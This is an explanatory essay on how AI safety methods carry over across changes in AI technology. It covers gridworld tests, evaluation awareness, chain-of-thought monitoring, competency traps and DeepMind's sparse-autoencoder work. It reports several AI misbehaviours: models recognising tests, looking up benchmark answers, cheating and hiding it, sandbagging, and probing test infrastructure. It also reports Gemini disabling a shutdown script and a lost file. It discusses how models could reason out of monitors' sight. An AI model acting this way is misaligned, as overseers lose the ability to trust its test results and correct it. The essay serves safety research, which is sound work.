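Çağatan and Zhao turned the gridworlds into text in 2026 and gave them to four language models. The prompts included the grid, the model's own symbol and the available moves, but not the goal or the rewards. Models still perform differently in some of the worlds. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth on one arrow tile, and continued after noting in its reasoning that it was oscillating, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track and nearly reached the maximum score. Other worlds have become too easy. All four models nearly solved the one in which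 a robot must cross an island without touching the water.

A safe score can also mean something different from what it meant in 2017. One world tests whether an agent will let people switch it off. An interruption tile lies on the agent's route, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, once it was shut down, concluded that it must have picked the object up.

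The absent-supervisor scores have a similar problem. All four models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so their hidden scores, which were 13 to 18 points lower than their visible ones, don't show that they cheated when unwatched. A model that always crosses the tile once loses 30 hidden points every time but 30 visible points only half the time, which produces an average gap of 15. The agents of 2017 had a million training steps in which to learn that the tile was penalized only under supervision, while the language models were never told that the tile was bad. The result is therefore weak evidence about evaluation awareness.

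Çağatan and Zhao also used RL to train smaller models on the worlds, which widened the gap between visible and hidden scores. The models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they stuck with it before they had found the safe one. Agents that began with random moves did not have this problem.

Researchers still use the gridworld tests, mainly as an easy way to reproduce a failure on demand, but the questions behind them are now applied more widely. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* pairs five of the gridworlds with realistic versions of the same problems, such as a database migration and a compliance review. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability, problems with multiple agents and the oversight of work that is hard to check, because these were harder to express as gridworlds. All three are now major parts of safety work, and a team that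 had taken its priorities from the test suite would have missed them.

### From single answers to long tasks

In most early behavioural tests of language models, a tester sent a prompt and a person or a program graded the answer. To test an agent, a tester needs a realistic task, a computing environment in which the agent can do it, and a way to read a very long record of what it did.

METR (2025) published a dataset of 10,919 records of agents working on 403 software and research tasks, labelled for behaviour such as reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), so that researchers can check how accurate their monitors are. Monitor accuracy was hardly an issue when a person could read every answer. AISI revised its own cheating monitor several times and compared it with examples that staff had found by hand, but it still treats the resulting figures as lower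 bounds.

Long tasks with internet access also give a model more chances to work out that it is being tested. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes deduced which benchmark it was taking, then looked up the answers online and decoded them.

When Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the measured rate fell to 0%. The model was much better than its predecessors at recognising a test (evaluation awareness), and it behaved well when it did. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then intervened inside the model, using a method described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). They recorded the model's internal activity on prompts such as "you're in a test" and on prompts saying that it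 was talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activity while it ran. This made the model less inclined to think it was in a test, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The 8% is a better estimate than 0%, but it may not be the true rate, because the intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness and changing a model's internal activity can affect its behavior in other ways. The 8% does show that the original result was not valid. Nothing in that result would have revealed the problem, since the tests were running as designed and had been informative on earlier models.

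Anthropic kept the test scenarios and added a check on how the model understood them. That check came from interpretability, a different specialism from behavioural testing. A safety team of only test writers could have reported 0% in good faith. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, adds that nobody could have studied the problem properly a year earlier, because models were not yet capable enough to show it. The fix was also simpler than many of the methods his field had been developing, such as the sparse autoencoders his own team spent most of 2024 on.

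Evaluation awareness also makes the cheating figures harder to interpret. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise the answers from training data, but a model could still detect that a scenario looks artificial. A cheating rate of 0.8% could therefore reflect honest habits, good recognition of tests, or both.

### Reading the chain of thought

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, so safety researchers had to invent little to start reading it. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought as the agent works and checks it for signs that the agent intends to misbehave. This can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, and can help explain an action that looks harmless by itself.

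In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other methods. They also called it imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it. The conclusion of *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several reasons for concern. Developers may train against the monitor, or accidentally let the chain of thought influence grading. Future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Even when developers reward only the final output, training can change the written reasoning, because the same network produces both.

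By late 2026, two groups had evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better because of better pretraining also reason better without writing. RL and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. Both trends make the written reasoning a less dependable record, and both come from developers' efforts to make models more capable. OpenAI concluded that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

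AISI reached a similar view by different means. In May 2026, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to warn that oversight could deteriorate. AISI then tracked the properties relevant to oversight when it tested new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In a companion post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI argues that oversight matters all the more because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

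The evidence is stronger on the direction of change than on its speed. OpenAI measured what models can do, and it describes its measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can reason silently may still write out its reasoning most of the time. But the two groups agree on the direction despite using different methods, and neither found a trend that would reverse the decline without deliberate effort.

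Other safety methods would also suffer if the chain of thought became unreliable. Çağatan and Zhao needed it to discover that a result that looked safe was a misunderstanding. Testers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested because it writes this in its chain of thought. Once a model can suspect a test without writing so, testers will need to examine its internal activity, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. This gives safety teams a reason to build the replacement while the chain of thought is still reliable enough to check it against.

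### Do problems outlast tools?

| Method | System it was built for | What survived | What had to be rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Game-playing agents and simulated robots | The problem and the procedure | What people compare, limits on drift from the pretrained model, help for the judges |
| Remedies for reward hacking | RL agents with hand-written rewards | The problem, and trip wires as a tool | Tests for agents with tools and for teams, and most of the remedies |
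| Gridworlds | Agents trained from scratch in one small world | The problems, and some of the worlds as quick tests | Text versions, realistic tasks, the interpretation of scores |
| Tests of single answers | Chat models | The basic procedure | Tasks, environments, graders, checks for evaluation awareness |
| Reading the chain of thought | Reasoning models | Still in use, but weakening | Nothing yet, though it may need a replacement |

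Safety problems have mostly outlasted the tools used to study them. Learning from human preferences is a large exception, because the procedure itself carried over from simulated robots to language models. It required only an agent that RL could train and a person who could compare two results, and both were still available after the shift. Gridworlds depended on more specific assumptions, such as an agent that knew nothing except its own experience in the grid. Whether safety work survives a shift may depend more on how much it assumes about the system than on whether it contributes a problem, a procedure or a tool.

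A problem statement also survives easily if it is broad enough. "How can we build agents that do not exploit errors in the reward?" will remain relevant for as long as developers use rewards. Amodei and colleagues did better by predicting that the problem would grow and giving reasons. But someone who had read only their paper would not have known how to test a language model in 2026, let alone how to run the check that rescued the Sonnet 4.5 tests.

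The five lines of work are a biased sample, since they are well known largely because something in them lasted. A complete list from the time would be a fairer sample. Amodei and colleagues proposed ten remedies for reward hacking, of which perhaps three have obvious descendants in current practice: trip wires, isolating the agent from whatever computes its reward, and using a second model to check the first. The same paper discussed ways to prevent side effects, including penalizing an agent for changing its surroundings or for gaining influence over them. Neither penalty seems to play much part in how labs make agents safe today. Agents still cause side effects, such as the loss of one team's 9,100-megabyte file.

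Even a complete list from those years would be biased, because some of the researchers became unusually influential. Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later co-founded Anthropic. Leike, who co-wrote both the human-preferences and the gridworlds papers of 2017, later led alignment work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. All three could decide which problems large teams would study, so some of their questions may have lasted because of who asked them. Researchers without that influence also proposed problems and methods in those years, and safety teams have dropped plenty of their own work without publishing anything about it. Ordinary safety methods probably survive much less often than the table suggests.

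## Whether today's methods would work on a different kind of AI

Today's leading AI systems all start from pretraining, which gives current safety methods a common base. A future kind of AI might lack that base. For example, it could keep learning while it works, do much of its reasoning in formal symbols, or learn to pursue goals before it knows much about the world. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks how recent an ancestor such a system would share with language models. That ancestor might be the Transformer, or only neural networks in general. The more distant it is, the less safely a team can assume that its current methods will still work.

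### The case for carry-over

Safety teams should be able to apply much of today's safety work directly to a new kind of AI. This assumes that the new system is at least as capable as today's models, though not vastly more capable than people, and that developers can still train it to do particular things.

Behavioural tests transfer most easily because they need only inputs and outputs. A tester can ask for help with a pathogen and grade the reply the same way, whatever kind of system wrote it. The software used to run the tests, such as auditing agents that question a model automatically, also transfers easily.

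A safety team can also rerun an experiment on any system it can train. For example, it could repeat Anthropic's experiment on whether learning to cheat leads to other misbehaviour, or have one group train a hidden goal into the system and another try to find it. The team would need new results, but it would already know which experiments were worth running, and AI coding assistants could reduce the work of repeating them.

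Interpretability seems more tied to one design, but some of it rests on general facts about representation. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. There are three reasons to expect this to work on other kinds of AI. Any general system needs only a little of its knowledge for a given task. A few active features are easier to understand than thousands, whatever the system. And systems that learn about the same world may come to represent it in similar ways, an idea called the natural representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, researchers might be able to translate a new system's internal activity into concepts already identified in language models. There is less reason to expect that steering methods would transfer, such as the one Anthropic used to make Sonnet 4.5 less suspicious of tests. Chain-of-thought monitoring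 would not work at all on a system that doesn't write out any reasoning.

Safety work can also transfer indirectly, because today's models will probably help people build and study their successors. A model with bad intentions could sabotage that work. To be useful, even a model with honest intentions must try hard on problems whose answers are hard to check, and admit when it has not solved them. However, a more helpful model also speeds up the work of making AI more capable.

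### Christiano's 2016 bet

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research on learning from human preferences, made an early case for working with known techniques. He thought people might build "prosaic" AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the breadth of human ability) that requires no fundamentally new idea about intelligence. He put the chance at more than 10% and argued that safety researchers should make this possibility their largest focus because they could start on it immediately.

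Christiano answered the worry about unknown details partly with arithmetic. If a safety method works for only one design, and the most likely design has probability p, a researcher who bets on that design has probability p of doing useful work. Knowing the right design in advance would therefore make the work at most 1/p times as productive. If p is 25%, waiting for certainty gains at most a factor of four, and the researcher loses the years spent waiting. Christiano also expected any other kind of AGI to share many techniques with prosaic AGI.

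Christiano's bet has done well so far. Developers reached today's systems mainly by scaling up neural networks and known training methods, and his own method carried over from simulated robots to language models. But he expected RL to be the most likely way to train superhuman systems, and did not foresee how far pretraining on text would go first. He also thought the details of the system would matter little to safety work at that stage. That was roughly right for general approaches but would be wrong for tests today, as the case of Sonnet 4.5 shows. This record is stronger evidence that he was right to start in 2016 than that the final system will be prosaic.

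### Reasons to expect less

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis thinks that researchers are drawing conclusions about AGI from a different kind of system. Ruthenis accepts the evidence that language models do not secretly plot, but takes it to show that they are not AGI. The classic fears concern systems that can pursue goals as flexibly as people do. Ruthenis compares studying language models to learn about AGI to studying the hand-written opponents in 2000s video games to learn about language models.

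Ruthenis mainly worries about a developer that has good reasons to believe its current design is safe. The developer might make a small change to overcome one of the design's limitations, without noticing that the safety argument depended on that limitation, and then deploy the new system as "just an LLM" with a tweak. Henderson and Clark described a similar kind of error. Ruthenis expects labs to need some such change, and still thought in *A Bear Case* (2025) that no known way of improving AI would be enough for AGI.

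The weak point in Ruthenis's argument is the claim that there is nearly no relevant data. A reviewer replied below the 2023 essay that language models probably share some of the brain's key methods, and that a system trained to predict people's decisions might come to make its own. Since then, language-model agents have cheated, hidden the cheating and tried to get into the infrastructure used to test them. This looks more like the behaviour Ruthenis expected only from future systems, which makes the data more relevant and less reassuring. But the reviewer agrees with Ruthenis that good behaviour by current models does not show that alignment is easy, because the theories that predict catastrophe later also predict roughly what people see now.

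John Wentworth is less hostile to current work and more selective about it. In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* (2022), he keeps using today's imperfect framework because he doesn't know enough to guess the next one, but he looks for results that don't depend on the current one's details. His model is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which says that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. Noether's proof covered only classical physics and quantum mechanics made it obsolete, but the principle survived and helped physicists find the new laws.

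Wentworth's cautionary example is Chris Olah's interpretability team, which did impressive work on image models and then, in his view, restarted from "roughly square zero" on Transformers. He advised such teams to look for tools that work on both kinds of model. He also predicted a new paradigm in less than five years. Reasoning models arrived less than three years later, but whether they count as a new paradigm depends on how large a change he had in mind.

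Taylor et al. (2016) suggest a further criterion: a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or being unable to think of a strategy. A test that works only while the model fails to recognise it as a test is unsatisfactory by this criterion.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes the most detailed case that today's methods would not work on a different kind of AI. He expects a "brain-like" AI that learns through RL and planning, without a stage of learning to imitate people. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that today's models are fairly safe because of imitation. Pretraining turns an observation (a person wrote this word here) directly into a behaviour (write this word here), so models pick up human habits and decency along with skills.

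Byrnes illustrates the point with partly made-up numbers. A model's chance of writing a correct proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RL on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining then multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, or about 156 doublings, and all later training multiplies it by 300, or about 8 doublings. Byrnes accepts that this balance could change if developers scale up RL enough, and he would then worry more about language models too.

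A brain-like AI would get its aims from a reward that programmers write in code, so Byrnes expects the old problems of reward hacking to return in full. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* argues that language models have an advantage here, because trainers can show them examples of good behaviour without defining it. A new design might lose that advantage, although a commenter on that piece notes that some alternatives to neural networks would be easier to inspect.

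Byrnes also doubts indirect transfer. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he compares language models to search engines and programming libraries, which help researchers without replacing them. He expects the new AI to go from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years. He thinks that by the time it could help with alignment, making it superintelligent would be the easier job.

Some of this looks weaker than it did in 2025. In a 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes conceded that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models could do, though he still thinks they struggle with tasks unlike anything in their training data. He also encourages others to work on language-model safety. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he withdrew the word "plateau" and compared language models to chess engines, which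 keep improving at chess without gaining other abilities. This version is harder to refute, because unless he says which abilities language models will continue to lack, progress on any one ability no longer counts against it.

### Will a new system generalise in the same way?

Both sides can agree that a safety team could run its tests on a new system. They disagree about whether that system would generalise from its training in ways similar to today's systems. If it does, test scores and rerun experiments will mean about what they meant before, but otherwise the team won't know what its results predict.

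The natural representation hypothesis, which holds that different systems learn similar concepts, doesn't imply that they will have similar motivations. In an example from Byrnes, an observer with no social instincts watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer can learn what Ahmed wants, what he believes and what the queue leads to without wanting to join it. Similarly, two systems could have the same concept of honesty while only one of them cares about being honest. This suggests that tools for reading a system's concepts might still work after a change that makes its test scores misleading, although the tests are easier to run.

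One reply to Byrnes is that developers can mix imitation with almost any other kind of training, and have strong reasons to, because text is an easy source of knowledge. A brain-like system that began as a language model might keep some of that model's habits. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes answers that the influence of early imitation will fade if a system keeps learning far beyond human knowledge. Nobody has tested this on the kind of system he has in mind.

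### A sycophancy test on a system that keeps learning

Suppose a safety team wants to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It asks a language model 200 factual questions that the model normally gets right, but has the user confidently state a wrong answer first. The sycophancy score is the share of questions on which the model adopts the user's answer. The team has found that models scoring above 20% also tend to endorse bad plans in real conversations, so it treats a low score as a good sign.

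The team then tests a system that learns from every conversation and gets a reward when users approve. On Monday, it gives in on 8 of the 200 questions, a score of 4%.

The questions, grading and arithmetic still work. The team knows how the system behaved on Monday, and a score of 60% would have been alarming whatever the design. But the team can no longer use the 4% score to predict how the system will behave later. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before release, so users get the model that was tested. By Friday, this system may have learned from thousands of users who like being agreed with. It may also have learned from the test, so running it again would not be a clean repeat.

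The low score could also have a different cause. A language model might stick to its answer because it imitates people who correct mistakes, while the new system might have learned only that contradicting people works in short quizzes. Byrnes describes an AI that spends six months working out a start-up's strategy, and points out that an outside checker could not judge one of its decisions without the knowledge the AI had built up. The team has an answer key for the quiz, but six months into a project like that, it may be unable to tell whether the system agrees with the founder out of sycophancy or because the founder is right.

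The team would have to revalidate the link between the score and later behaviour, and find out how long it holds. It could compare Monday's score with real conversations a day, a week and a month later, then set a new threshold and decide how often to retest. It could also make two copies of the system, give one a week of users who reward agreement and the other a week of users who reward correction, and test both. If they scored 30% and 3%, Monday's 4% would be little help in predicting the system's later behaviour. Testing copies would also stop the original from learning the test, though the team would see only the effects of experiences it had thought to include.

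### Evidence that would favour either side

Friendly behaviour by current models is poor evidence because both sides expect it, so the effect of more RL is more informative. Byrnes predicted in 2025 that RL on checkable tasks would make language models more inclined to lie and cheat, since it rewards success by any means. The low cheating rates that Gray Swan found for some models suggest that this is not inevitable, unless those models are just good at recognising tests. Byrnes allowed that better training could reduce the problem. Hidden misbehaviour that kept rising with the amount of RL despite better training would support his view, while the other side would gain support if such misbehaviour stayed rare in tests that models could not recognise.

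Researchers could test the disputed premise more directly by giving the same narrow training to a language model and to an agent that learned by RL from scratch. If cheating spread to other behaviour in both, and a test validated on one predicted the behaviour of the other, there would be a much stronger case that today's methods carry over. The little evidence so far is mixed at best. In Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, RL led language models into a trap that agents that started with random moves avoided.

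Byrnes's own test, a thought experiment from the comments on his 2026 essay, is to seal millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and see whether they invent new sciences, as people did without outside help. He thinks current models would fail, and that any system that succeeded would have to select ideas by their consequences, which he expects to make it ruthless. A lab could try a much smaller version by isolating a group of agents with memory for a few weeks and checking whether their knowledge kept growing, and whether the safety tests from the first day still predicted their behaviour on the last.

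## Competency traps

If a safety team's test scores no longer predict how a new kind of AI behaves in use, the team needs new methods, and its skill with the old ones can get in the way. Levitt and March (1988) call this a competency trap in *Organizational Learning*. An organisation falls into one when good results with an inferior procedure lead it to practise that procedure more, so it never gets enough practice with a better one to make switching worthwhile.

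Two kinds of learning happen together here. An organisation learns which of its routines to use, where a routine can be a rule, a procedure, a technology or a shared belief. It also gets better at the routines it uses. For example, a company may be choosing between software systems while its staff become more skilled with the ones they already have. Any comparison then mixes up how good each system could be with how well the staff currently use it. Roughly,

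result = potential × skill.

Someone who sees only the result can't tell a poor method from a good method that nobody has practised.

Practice can make work much more efficient. Studies of aircraft factories from the 1930s onwards found that the labour cost of the nth airframe was roughly that of the first multiplied by n⁻ᵃ, where a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the labour cost per airframe by about 20%, and the hundredth airframe takes less than a quarter of the labour of the first.

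Levitt and March see no problem with specialising in a routine if it also has the most potential. The risk of staying with a worse routine is greatest when newer routines are better than older ones, because the organisation gets good at the worse ones first. Safety teams are often in this position. According to Levitt and March, the old routine is less likely to survive when the gap in potential is large. Getting good at a new routine quickly also reduces the risk, while deciding quickly between routines increases it.

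### Why the old method keeps winning

*The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes a choice between exploitation (using and improving what the organisation already knows) and exploration (looking for new knowledge). The benefits of exploitation usually come sooner and are more certain, and more of them go to the people who did the work. A manager who expects to change jobs in a year has little reason to wait for the benefits of exploration.

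Improving a method can also keep a team from looking for another. A safety team that patches its test after every miss feels less pressure to ask whether it has the right test. Experience may not correct the mistake either, because the worst failures are rare. Levinthal and March expect most people who work in nuclear safety to overestimate how safe they can make a plant, because they almost never see anything go wrong.

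"The Myopia of Learning" also describes the opposite of a competency trap, a failure trap, in which an organisation keeps replacing its methods before it has learned to use any of them. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to do badly at first. If the organisation is also slow to lower its expectations, it responds to each disappointment by looking for something else. A safety team that rebuilt its tests for every new model could fall into this trap.

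Foresight does not fully remove the bias that leads to competency traps. In *Revisiting the competency trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) consider a rational learner who follows the best possible strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation. The payoffs of one option start high and fall with practice, while those of the other start low and rise. Even when the two options have the same expected value, the learner comes to prefer the one that starts high.

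Competency traps arise because teams are more likely to notice when they have overrated a method than when they have underrated one. A team keeps using a method it overrates and so discovers the mistake, but it stops using a method it underrates and may never find out. Methods that start slowly are easier to underrate, so even a well-designed selection process will reject too many of them.

### Sixty faults or a hundred

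Suppose a safety team has an old test that could find 60 faults a quarter if used perfectly. The team has 90% skill with this test, so the team finds 54. A new test could find 100, but the team starts with 30% skill in it and gains ten percentage points with each quarter of use.

| Quarter | Old test finds | Skill with new test | New test finds | Old test, total | New test, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
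| 1 | 54 | 30% | 30 | 54 | 30 |
| 2 | 54 | 40% | 40 | 108 | 70 |
| 3 | 54 | 50% | 50 | 162 | 120 |
| 4 | 54 | 60% | 60 | 216 | 180 |
| 5 | 54 | 70% | 70 | 270 | 250 |
| 6 | 54 | 80% | 80 | 324 | 330 |

A team that tried the new test for three quarters would see it do worse than the old test in each one, and could honestly report that the old test was better. The new test overtakes the old one in quarter 4, but its cumulative total does not exceed the old test's until quarter 6.

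If the next technical shift makes both tests useless after five quarters, a team that switched will have found 20 fewer faults than if it had kept the old test. If the shift comes after eight quarters, and skill stops rising at 90%, the team will have found 78 more. Whether staying with the old test is a trap therefore depends on how soon the next shift comes. Five quarters is a realistic interval in AI, since agents became the centre of attention within about a year of the first public reasoning model.

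Changing the numbers shows why Levitt and March's two conditions matter. If the team gained 20 points of skill a quarter, the new test's total would be ahead by quarter 4. If the new test could find only 70 faults, and skill again stopped at 90%, its total wouldn't be ahead until quarter 17. A team in a fast-moving field would usually be right to ignore an improvement that small.

The example leaves out some things that favour switching. It counts all faults equally, though one fault that could lead to a catastrophe may matter more than 20 minor ones. Skill with the new test might also help with whatever comes next. But the example also leaves out uncertainty, which favours staying with the old test. The team in the example knows that the new test could find 100 faults, while a real team has to guess, and most promising new methods turn out to be worse than they look.

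### Other reasons a team might not switch

A team that keeps an inferior method may not be in a competency trap. The clearest test would be to train newcomers equally in both methods. If the newcomers found more faults using the new method, but experienced staff still preferred the old one after a short trial, unequal practice would probably explain the staff's preference.

Sunk-cost reasoning looks similar to a competency trap from outside. In one experiment in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), students imagined that they ran an airline company and decided whether to fund a plane that radar could not detect. A competitor had just started selling a faster and more economical one. When the company had already spent most of a $10 million budget and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students chose to pay for the rest. When the company had spent nothing and would be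 using its last $1 million, only 10 of 60 chose to fund the plane. In another group, the amount was $10 million instead of $1 million, and again 10 of 60 chose to fund it, so a suspicion that a cheap plane would be a bad one does not explain the difference.

In a competency trap, past effort has given the team a real advantage with the old test, which will find 54 faults next quarter while the new one will find only 30. Sunk-cost reasoning relies on money already spent, which gives no such advantage. A lab could check for it by showing the same forecasts to people who built the old test and to equally skilled people who did not. If only the builders wanted to keep using the old test, their past investment would probably be the reason.

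Leonard-Barton (1992), in *Core capabilities and core rigidities*, offers the broader explanation that a firm's core capabilities, which include its technical systems, skills, management systems and values, can also inhibit innovation. A safety team could master a new test and still go back to the old one because promotions and prestige depended on using the old one. It would be evidence of a core rigidity if more training didn't change which test the team used but a new promotion rule did.

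A team that only lacks resources will adopt the new method soon after it gets the staff or computing power, while a team in a competency trap is likely to use them for the old method. If the team has already run the new test and found a serious fault, but the company releases the model unchanged, the problem is the team's lack of authority, which a better test will not fix.

These causes can occur together. For example, a team without authority may stop learning new methods because its findings never change anything.

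### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, is a good case because it published both its hopes and its disappointments. In a 2024 progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The most ambitious hope was that the features the autoencoders find would match the true concepts in the model, so that researchers could read off which ones it was using.

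Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so researchers relied on internal metrics. An autoencoder turns the model's activity into features and then tries to rebuild the activity from them. Researchers judged an autoencoder to be better if it had a lower reconstruction error for the same number of active features. The team found designs that improved this trade-off, but it could not say how low the error had to be for the tool to be useful, or how much a small improvement mattered.

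The team then took on the practical task of detecting harmful requests from users, including requests disguised with a jailbreak (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). It trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from a different distribution, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. Some test prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

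The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. It multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "harmful". Smith and colleagues expected the probe to do well on familiar examples, but they thought a detector built on a few meaningful features would do better on new jailbreaks because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

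The opposite happened. On the new examples, the linear probe had a better than 99.9% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. Detectors using about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

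The autoencoders did help in one way, by showing that only the harmless examples in the training data included questions. A detector could therefore have relied on question marks to identify harmless text. The team removed this clue, which helped the linear probe too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found a similar pattern across many more datasets. Simpler methods matched even the sparse autoencoders' (SAEs') successes at spotting bad data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recalled that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative, although "we really wanted SAEs to win".

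Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the harmful-intent test had shown. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe, because a detector that uses few concepts does not necessarily generalise better. Smith and colleagues had also become unsure that it would. Nanda replied that the change of direction was also based on autoencoders' failures on several other practical tasks, their known flaws, and the fact that their few successes seemed niche or contrived. Marks's point weakens the harmful-intent result as evidence about what autoencoders contain, but a team choosing a detector still has good reason to choose the probe.

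### Proxy tasks and simple baselines

In 2025 the team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept using them to generate hypotheses. It began to organise its work around proxy tasks, which researchers can measure now and which stand in for goals they cannot yet test. One example is searching for a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model. Success should make researchers more confident that they could find one that arose unintentionally.

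The team also began trying the simplest methods first, such as rewriting the prompt or reading the chain of thought. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The chain of thought suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused the model, and when the researchers told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Nanda said in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a conversation with Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, that prompting had been enough to solve the last two problems the team had tried.

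As with reconstruction error, a team can get good at a proxy task without getting closer to its goal. A lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" would score well on a test full of such models but miss a model that lies without writing anything so obvious. To guard against this, the team keeps checking whether progress on the task still means progress toward the goal, and replaces the task when it doesn't.

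A more basic objection is that proxy tasks discourage deep discovery. One critic argued that important breakthroughs often come from open-ended curiosity, and that before inventing mechanics, Newton could hardly have predicted how it would change the world. Denrell and Le Mens's result supports this objection, because a rule that favours early success will disadvantage ideas that need years of work.

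The team allows curiosity-driven projects but sets a time limit, often aiming for two weeks. At the end, the researchers should show that their findings help with some task, which they may choose afterwards. If they can't, the team recommends at most one extension. In the invented example, a one-quarter trial with one extension would have ended with the new test finding 40 faults and the old test finding 54, and the team in the example would have dropped the new test even though it was the better method.

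The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and it wants some of the field to keep doing it. But it argues that researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it, and that many stay too long with unproductive ideas. It also accepts longer time limits where results take longer to arrive. This answer is reasonable for a field with many groups, but less reassuring if every well-funded group adopts the same rule.

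Teams could do better by considering how fast a method is improving as well as how good it is. The new test's rise from 30 to 40 faults would have been a reason to continue. Sparse autoencoders also improved on the harmful-intent task after training on chat data, but the team tried several variations of that training and found little difference between them, which was some evidence that the easy gains were over.

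### Trap, failed bet or escape?

The original decision looks like a reasonable bet. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it had been worth seeing how far ambitious interpretability could go. He once saw a low chance that the field would be enormously important, but now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal".

There is some evidence of a competency trap in how researchers judged sparse autoencoders, with unequal practice making the familiar tool look better than it was. In Anthropic's version of the hidden-goal exercise, a team with sparse autoencoders won. Nanda called the comparison a bit unfair, because the field had spent a year getting good at autoencoders but not a year getting good at finding hidden goals without them. He thought that researchers had since become much better at the simpler approach.

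The harmful-intent result fits the idea less well. In a competency trap, the better method looks worse because nobody has practised it, but the linear probe won without long practice. The team seems to have stayed with autoencoders mainly because it was comparing them with one another. Levitt and March's term "superstitious learning" fits better. It describes people who have a strong sense that they are learning but are wrong about how their actions lead to results. The team was reducing the reconstruction error but had little evidence that this made the tool more useful.

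Taste probably also played a part. Nanda told Clymer that he used to want "pure and principled techniques" and so neglected flawed ones that might have worked. This is closer to Leonard-Barton's core rigidities, which include values. Sunk-cost reasoning is a poor explanation because it would lead a team to continue after a large investment, and this team stopped.

Overall, the bet failed and went on too long because the team's metrics were poor, but the team then abandoned it fairly quickly. The team thinks it would have learned much faster if it had used proxy tasks from the start. It also had an easier situation than many safety teams, because it could choose its own research methods and did not have to persuade the company to delay a product.

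Whether moving away from sparse autoencoders was a successful escape depends partly on how much they improve. Smith and colleagues said they might return to them if someone made progress on the main flaws. If improved versions beat simple methods at tasks safety teams care about, the 2025 decision would look more like the failure trap, in which an organisation gives up too soon on a method that is slow to show results. Meanwhile, the simple methods have proved useful, and Google DeepMind now uses probes to catch misuse of Gemini.

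## Firms that failed when their technology changed, and firms that did not

Polaroid, Kodak and Nokia are the usual examples of companies that lost their market to a new technology. All three saw the technology coming and spent heavily on it, so lack of foresight is a poor explanation for their failures. Detailed studies attribute the failures to different causes, not all of which could affect a safety team.

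### Polaroid

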